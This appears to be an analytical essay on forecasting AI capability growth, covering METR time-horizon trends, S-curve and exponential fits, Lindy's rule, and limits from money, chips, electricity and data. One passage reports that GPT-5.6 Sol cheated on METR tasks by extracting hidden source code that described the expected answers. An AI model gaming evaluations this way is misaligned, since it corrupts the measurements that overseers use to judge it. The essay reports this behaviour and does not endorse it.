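If developers halve a model's error rate per step every year, the length of task it can complete doubles every year, while its score on a benchmark of single steps levels off like the top of an S-curve. Any percentage score must level off as it approaches 100%. A model that scores 99% can gain only one more point, but removing nine-tenths of its remaining errors would let it complete tasks ten times as long. The same would happen if the model learned to notice and repair nine of every ten mistakes.

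In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that required neither knowledge nor planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn they told the model which words to look up, and the model added their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones were nearly perfect on a single turn, so a single-turn test would have missed most of the difference.

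The experiment also showed a flaw in the formula, because accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, which Sinha and colleagues confirmed by planting errors in the record of earlier turns. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting models reason before each answer largely removed it. This may be one reason why reasoning models can complete much longer tasks.

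METR's data, however, do not look like the result of random slips alone. With a constant error rate, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be roughly 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated runs of the same task by the same model. If the runs were independent and success depended only on the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Models evidently fail many tasks because they cannot do them, and making fewer slips would not help with those tasks.

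### Does a 50% success rate matter?

After METR put Claude Mythos at 16 hours, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He wrote that reliability is the main weakness of these systems and that METR publishes no results at 95% or 99%. He is right about the level. For someone who needs a task done properly most of the time, the 27-minute figure is more relevant than the 4 hours 49 minutes.

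The effect on the trend is less clear. If success falls with task length in the same way for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as quickly. Despite his objections, Witkin notes that models improved at a similar rate on both. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. Its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, and it outperformed them mostly on longer tasks. If later models followed this pattern, the 50% horizon would keep doubling while the tasks that users can safely hand over stayed short.

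### Benchmarks against work inside AI companies

OpenAI's estimates of its research agents' performance offer a check outside METR's tests. Between March and October 2026, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These percentages can be turned into rough time horizons. Take the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's kind of logistic curve through them:

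| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% result is less certain because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to those of a quarter of an hour. Two dates are also too few to show whether growth at either level is exponential.

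Naam concentrates on the horizon at 80% success. METR has no such figures for the newest models, so he converts the models' ECI scores into METR horizons. This gives a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes and Google's at about 9, so the benchmark projection is too high by a factor of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. When he compares company data with projections for matching models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, they are 111 and 114. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either projection implied.

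The gap is probably real, but its size depends on the conversion. METR considers even 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its old tasks, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is well beyond anything it had measured when it fitted the trend. Naam himself raises the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure.

METR and OpenAI may also measure the length of a task differently. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who already know its code, the same job counts as longer on METR's scale. If a newcomer needed five times as long, the ratio of 33 would shrink to about 7.

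Naam also discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Hanania has since used Naam's chart to argue that capability graphs can mislead, but he didn't test the comparison.

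Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing tasks a machine can mark, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this explanation. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest figure, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Benchmark scores have risen fastest in programming, yet agents did worse on this code than on writing to colleagues. A benchmark problem includes everything needed to solve it, whereas code inside a company has to fit a large system that other people keep changing. The tasks in these categories may also differ in length, which would explain part of the spread.

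The remaining objection is that some real tasks may be impossible for any agent because it lacks a password, a piece of equipment or a fact that only one colleague knows. This could explain why the 80% horizon barely moves. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, it can never reach 80%, however short the tasks or good the model. The 50% horizon would keep rising. Employers still need the impossible tasks done, so the low 80% horizon correctly describes how much work they can hand over today. But a company could raise it by giving its agents better access, even if the models didn't improve.

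## Can forecasters tell when an exponential is about to bend?

Forecasters usually cannot tell from the curve alone. An S-curve stays close to an exponential until it approaches its inflection point, and measurements of AI are too rough to reveal the small difference between them. Forecasters do better when they can estimate the ceiling from something other than the curve, as Hubbert did for US oil. Ge and colleagues predicted too early a plateau in METR's time horizon, and a forecaster who expected the exponential to continue also guessed too low.

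### How far an S-curve falls short

Suppose an exponential E matches the early part of a logistic curve y with ceiling K. Then

(E − y) / E = y / K

The shortfall equals the share of the ceiling that the curve has reached. It is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% at the inflection point. The growth rate falls by the same percentage. For a quantity that starts out doubling every four months, this gives:

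| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall | Doubling time at the current rate | Time until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 27 months |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 months | 0 |

A gap of 15%, which Modis considered too large to miss, is easy to miss in measurements of time horizons. In January METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes on its enlarged set of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. The lower end is 47% below the estimate. If an exponential predicted 320 minutes but the true curve had reached 47% of its ceiling, the true horizon would be 170 minutes. A single measurement this rough might not reveal the difference.

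Comparisons between models are more precise than the interval suggests, because all the models attempt largely the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise every horizon. Measuring several models also makes a bend easier to detect. But the slope of the trend is uncertain too. METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161, so growth could be almost a fifth slower than the estimate. Forecasters also have to fit the exponential to the same data they use to look for a bend, and a slightly flatter exponential can account for part of the shortfall.

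### The same problem in epidemics

Epidemiologists face this problem with a much better understanding of the process. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, an infected person initially infects β others per day, and infected people recover or die at the rate m. A lockdown moves healthy people into confinement at the rate q, and they leave it at the rate p. Infections grow at the rate β − m before the lockdown, and eventually at the rate

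β × p/(p + q) − m

If this is negative, infections peak and decline. If it is positive, they keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until few people are left to infect. With one set of values based on the Spanish data, the doubling time lengthens from 1.7 to 31 days. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend alone doesn't show whether the epidemic is ending.

Using data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26% chance that Spain's lockdown would make the epidemic peak. It peaked around 18 April. But Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the forecast may still have been reasonable for the earlier measures.

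Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues used their own model to generate artificial data, with no noise or gaps, for an epidemic that would keep growing. A fit to the growth phase still allowed widely different futures, including a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

They also point out that logistic and Gompertz curves cannot describe growth that slows without stopping. A forecaster who fits one to such growth will find a ceiling that doesn't exist. The same could happen if the doubling time of METR's horizon lengthened from four months to eight and then stayed there.

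Estimates are much better once the bend has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examined the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, where cases levelled off and then rose again in a second wave. Its method could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. One day after the second wave's turning point, the estimated final number of cases was 223, with a range from 200 to 247. Twelve days later the estimate had settled at 249, just above that range.

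Outside knowledge can improve a forecast before the curve bends. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Mosquitoes become scarce there from May, so the turning point probably had to come before that month. When the researchers assumed a date close to the true one, their estimate of the final size improved. Nobody has comparable outside evidence about when the progress of language models will reach its turning point.

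### A plateau forecast from February 2026

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had tried a sigmoid in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and placed the inflection point far in the future. In Ge and colleagues' two-part formula, the reasoning component bends later, in June 2026.

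They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons. The last column of the table gives the square root of this average, a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part formula, S-curves | Results on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
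| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part formula, flexible curves | Results on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part formula, exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic has a much smaller error, 27 against 340, but it is the only curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to minimise this error. The last row shows how much that matters. If reasoning has no weight, the two-part exponential formula becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so its best possible error cannot be larger than that of METR's curve. Its actual error is eight times as large, mainly because Ge and colleagues fitted it to something else.

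### Why minutes and logarithms favour different curves

The sum of squared errors in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. On the tasks used for the fit, METR estimated a time horizon of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A curve that predicts twice GPT-4's horizon adds 29 to the sum, while one that misses Codex-Max's by 10% adds 299. If the errors are measured in logarithms instead, the same miss on GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much as the one on Codex-Max.

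A fit in minutes therefore mostly describes 2025, when the horizon rose by a fairly steady number of minutes per month. That rise could be the nearly straight middle of an S-curve, but it could also be an exponential, because the two are hard to distinguish over so short a period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and Codex-Max reached 173 in November. Halfway between those dates, a straight line gives 115 minutes and an exponential gives 98. Grok 4 came out almost exactly then, and METR measured its horizon at 109 minutes, with an interval from 48 to 235 that includes both values.

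Fitting METR's data in logarithms suits its measurement errors better than fitting it in minutes. For both GPT-4 and Codex-Max, the interval runs from roughly half to twice the estimate, so the percentage errors are similar but the error in minutes is far larger for the newer model. Castro and colleagues also fitted their epidemic data in logarithms, because a linear scale would have given too much weight to later days. Fitting in minutes may suit someone who cares only about the latest models, but most of the seven-year record then has little effect on the fit.

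Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the comparison of errors is unfair, that they tested each curve on the data they had fitted it to, and that their formulas have more parameters than METR's. Their two-part formula also leaves out other sources of progress, such as instruction tuning and better data. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present a plateau as an equally serious possibility that the data alone cannot rule out.

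### The models that followed

The single logistic has its inflection point in mid-2025 and implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, twice the horizon of the best models at that point. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

METR tested Opus 4.6 on its newer set of tasks, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old set. Raising the ceiling by 55% to adjust for this gives about 310 minutes. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes, which is still slightly above the adjusted ceiling.

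The two-part formula's forecasts have also been too low so far. Until July 2026 they stay close to METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. At that pace, Codex-Max's 173 minutes would have grown to about six hours by July, only half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. The plateau the formula predicts after July has yet to be tested.

Ge and colleagues were therefore wrong that the inflection point had already passed, but right that the data could not rule out a plateau soon afterwards, which is still true. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were improving rapidly, but such a report cannot show how long this will last.

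Forecasts are also harder to test against newer models. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how attempts to cheat were counted. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Two forecasters who counted cheating differently could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether the trend had bent.

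### Ajeya Cotra's underestimate

A forecaster could expect the exponential to continue and still forecast badly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits the prediction she made on 14 January for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, implied slightly under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

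In February, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, about half of Cotra's median forecast for December. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take that figure literally, because its interval is so wide. But METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

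She gave the long-run trend too much weight. A five-hour horizon in November 2025 that doubled every four months would reach about 48 hours by the end of 2026, above her 80th percentile. In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months requires a doubling about every 3.3 months, so her new guess relies on the fast recent pace as heavily as the old one relied on the slower trend. Both forecasts are about the kind of task METR measures, but Naam found much slower growth in OpenAI's internal work at an 80% success rate.

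Cotra also suggests why the curve might bend upward. People can usually divide a month-long project among themselves, which is almost impossible with a one-hour debugging job. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a much larger project by assigning pieces to others, and the horizon could then lengthen very quickly. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

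### Four trends that fit the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, tested how much the assumed shape of the trend matters. It estimated model ability and task difficulty together, as the ECI does, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's method does not.

The post fitted four trends on a logarithmic scale: a straight line (exponential growth), a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. To compare them, it estimated how well each would predict results left out of the fit. The four scores were so close that the data gave little reason to prefer any of them. The forecasts for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years were far apart:

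| Trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

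The gap between the straight line and the quadratic grows from 10 months at the first threshold to 31 months at the second. Each interval is calculated as if its own trend were correct, so none covers the uncertainty about the shape of the trend. The post also fits a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the assumption made before fitting, so the data contained almost no information about it.

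A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would favour a straight line or a slight upward curve. When the post's author added the older models, the four scores were still close, although all the smooth trends fit the change of pace around 2024 poorly. Leaving out existing results is also a weak test of a forecast, because a curve can predict the missing results of past models very well and still be wrong about future ones.

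The required success rate matters about as much as the shape. For a randomly chosen task and an 80% chance of success, the straight line reaches one month in October 2030, two years later than at 50%. A statistician who works with METR disputed this result. He built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the post's were far shorter. He suspected that the post's model treated errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, since METR estimated the times for many tasks rather than measuring them.

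The post treats all human times as exact, which makes its intervals too narrow. When ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in these times, the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. That correction is small compared with the effect of choosing between a straight line and an S-curve.

### Plateaus called too early

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that when several curves fit equally well, forecasters often go wrong by choosing the one that levels off because growth has to stop eventually. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off, but in many countries they kept falling. The International Energy Agency, in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, has repeatedly expected the growth in new solar installations to stop, but it continued. His third example is the fit by Ge and colleagues.

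Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed. Hubbert's forecast of an oil peak succeeded, and many people have extended exponentials too far. Alexander also notes that South Korea's birth rate may finally have levelled off the year before. A fair test would compare all the forecasts of plateaus with all the forecasts of continued growth. Still, his examples show that knowing a curve will eventually bend does little to help predict when.

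### Lindy's rule

Alexander recommends Lindy's rule to people who do not understand what drives a trend. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

The figure follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age and L its total length. The fraction a/L is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than t further years if L is greater than a + t, or equivalently if a/L is less than a/(a + t). The probability of that is a/(a + t), so

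chance of ending within t years = t / (a + t)

For a = 7 and t = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The chance of ending within seven years is 50%, and within ten years 59%.

The result depends heavily on how we measure age:

| Measure of age | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Years since neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Years since 2019 | 7 | 22% |
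| Doublings of METR's horizon since 2019, continuing at three a year | 14.4 | 29% |
| Years since progress sped up in 2024 | 2 | 50% |
| Total training compute used so far, growing 4.2-fold a year | | 94% |

Alexander says that the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed, which supports the 50% figure if the 2024 speed-up counts as a change. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the next change, which could be another speed-up. The seemingly absurd 94% would be the right figure if trends ended after using a certain amount of compute instead of after a certain number of years. Compute would grow almost 18-fold in two years, so most of the compute ever used would be used in those two years.

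"On average" is ambiguous too. The formula gives a median remaining time of seven years, but the mean is infinite because of a small chance that the trend lasts extremely long. If we instead choose a distribution from the same family with a mean remaining time of seven years, the chance that the trend lasts two more years falls to (7/9)², and the chance that it ends by then rises to 40%.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People ask how long a trend will last once it has become famous, which usually happens only after it has grown for some time. We are therefore more likely to be late in its life, in which case the formula underestimates the chance that it will end soon.

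### When a mechanism should replace the rule

Alexander considers Lindy's rule a last resort and thinks that understanding the process gives better forecasts. He asks anyone who expects an early plateau either to present a model of data centres and algorithmic progress or to explain why they reject the rule. This is a fair request, but people who forecast many more years of exponential growth should do the same.

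*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because a rising share of compute was being used for reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, though the forecast still has a year to run. If it fails, researchers can check whether the compute used for reinforcement learning grew differently than expected or whether another method replaced reinforcement learning. They could not do this with a failed forecast from Lindy's rule, which gives no mechanism for a slowdown.

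Castro and colleagues found, using data from their own model, that even a correct mechanism is of limited use without good numbers. For AI, forecasters have much better numbers for some causes of progress than for others. They can estimate how many chips factories will produce and how much power data centres will need over the next few years, and should use those estimates instead of Lindy's rule. Nobody has comparable figures for when researchers will invent the next method as important as reasoning, so Lindy's rule, which assumes ignorance, is harder to improve on there.

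## Which resources could slow progress within the next ten years?

Money is the resource most likely to slow the growth of computing power, because spending on AI is rising far faster than the income that pays for it. Memory chips are already scarce, and electricity and training text could each become a limit around 2029. These shortages would probably lengthen doubling times without stopping progress.

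### Money

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The first four planned about $725 billion of capital spending (buildings and equipment) for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). In October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the planned total at $720–740 billion, almost unchanged.

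World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of it. Taking it as $110 trillion, spending that grew by 77% a year would match it after n years, where

725 × 1.77^n = 110,000, so n = ln(152) / ln(1.77) ≈ 8.8

If the four companies' spending kept growing at the same rate, it would equal world output in about nine years, or less than a year later if world output grew by 5% a year. The growth rate of spending must therefore fall, probably long before 2035, because spending would pass a tenth of world output around 2031.

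Capability can keep rising when spending stops growing. Companies keep most of the chips they have, and Epoch AI estimates that each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. If the industry froze its spending at the 2026 level and few old chips wore out, then at recent growth rates the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow about 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029.

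The companies have already reached one limit, the cash their businesses generate. In June Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. It did for the four largest combined. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in that quarter, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after the results.

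They can raise the rest from investors. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America expects capital spending of up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If that estimate covers the same four companies, spending would grow by at most about 60%. How long investors will keep paying depends largely on AI revenue. It has grown very fast; Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

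OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They used perhaps 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share will reach about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, this takes three years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. Quadrupling it each year would then require capital spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

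### A forecast from 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. The table gives the paper's limits for four constraints. The last column shows when training runs would reach each limit if they grew fourfold a year from xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

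| Constraint | Largest run feasible by 2030, in operations | When fourfold growth would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2028–2031 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2029–2032 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028–2034 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2031–2034 |

The dates are rough because the limits on power, chips and data are based on supplies in 2030, and those supplies would be smaller before then and larger afterwards.

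Training compute grew as forecast until at least mid-2025. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and fourfold yearly growth from its release in March 2023 gives 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. Developers have disclosed too little since then to extend the comparison. Epoch AI expected electric power to be the first limit on growth and chips the second. It did not analyse in depth whether companies would pay for such large training runs, which has since become the most pressing question.

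### Chips

Epoch AI measures computing power in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. By the end of 2025, the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

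If yearly chip sales grew 2.5-fold each year, they would pass 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about that much yearly production by 2030, if one developer could obtain a fifth of it. At this growth rate, production would reach the required level about two years early.

Memory is the tightest part of the supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The model writes one token at a time, and at every step the chips must fetch 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes a rack of 72 Nvidia chips about 0.9 milliseconds. The calculations take less time, so the processors sit idle until the data arrives. Long tasks increase the delay, because the chips must also fetch stored data about everything the model has read and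 written so far.

This shortage will probably last beyond 2026. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, and that its profit margin has reached a record 72%. Samsung benefits when customers expect a shortage, but the margin shows that they are already paying high prices.

Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have served Kimi K2.6 at about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the longest ones. Worldwide demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Chips may therefore already be too scarce for the long requests that agents make. For short requests, even the highest estimate of demand would not catch up with supply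 until mid-2027 at these growth rates.

Users noticed the scarcity of compute in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding agent surged. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%.

Developers can respond by serving smaller models, and manufacturers by building more memory factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, could also give AI a larger share of its advanced production. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that devoting all of this production to AI until 2030 would allow training runs of 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 operations, if memory and packaging kept up.

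### Electricity

By July 2026 the world's AI chips were drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest AI data centres each have a capacity of around one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

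Power needs grow more slowly than compute. Meta used 27 megawatts to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, shorter number formats to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. In later work with EPRI, an American electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

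OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Internally, the company forecasts low double-digit gigawatts for 2027. If it reached 12 gigawatts and used a third for training, roughly the industry's current share, it would have 4 gigawatts for training about three years before 2030.

Building that much capacity is slow. In 2024, new American power plants waited about five years on average for a grid connection, transmission lines took around ten years, and transformers took up to two. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late, though construction or equipment, rather than the grid, could have caused the delays.

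A company can avoid the queue by building its own gas or solar plants, which takes under two years. It can also split a training run between distant sites, since they only need to exchange results after each batch of data. Signals would take about a tenth of a second per exchange even around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, allowing 240 million exchanges in 300 days. Epoch AI estimates that powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves by 2030, so the time needed to secure electricity is a bigger problem than its price for a company that can afford the chips.

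Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts that Meta's much larger Hyperion site will take four to five years. With such lead times, a developer must commit tens of billions of dollars before it knows whether the previous increase in scale was worth the money.

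### Data and latency

The largest known training datasets in 2024 contained about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI put the indexed web at around 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as much. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 30 times the data would also make the model 30 times as large, so training it would need 900 times the compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it would increase that much in about five years, and developers would run short of new text in 2029. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar date.

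Images and video might triple the supply of training data, which would allow training runs about ten times as large. Developers can also generate data with existing models and keep only the good examples. Epoch AI estimated that making a whole training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself. Doubling the total compute would delay a developer by only half a year if training compute grows fourfold a year. But nobody had shown that generated data worked for a whole frontier pre-training run, and the method works best where a computer can check the answers.

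Better training data can partly make up for having less of it, as Patel and Han's experiments on small models suggest. Reinforcement learning doesn't need new web text, so a shortage of such text would affect only part of training.

Latency, the delay while chips pass results to one another, would limit training even with unlimited chips and data. A model must process batches one after another, and each batch has to pass through all the model's layers, so a nine-month run can process only a limited number of batches. The lower estimate of this limit is 6,000 times the size of Grok 4's run. Larger batches or faster connections between chips would raise the limit.

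### How slower compute growth would affect capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that if compute growth halves, the growth rate of METR's time horizon will halve too. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

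dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter β describes how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of all research compute, then

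growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. Slower compute growth therefore reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. Doubling training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%, and on logarithmic scales a single slope shared by both families explained 91% of the variation within them. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and the researchers inferred most of the models' horizons from other benchmarks.

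The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

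In the model, compute is the only input to research on algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. Adding human researchers as an input changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that the horizon grows at a constant rate. Its doubling time has since fallen from seven months to about four, although OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A new method such as reasoning can evidently change the ratio between the growth rates of the horizon and of compute, which they treat as fixed.

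The faster pace also makes their dates too late. At four months per doubling from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027, before the assumed slowdown. The 80% horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, would reach that length in autumn 2028, or in mid-2029 if the growth rate halved at the start of 2028. A slowdown in compute would therefore matter most for work that has to be reliable.

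### Could running the models become too expensive?

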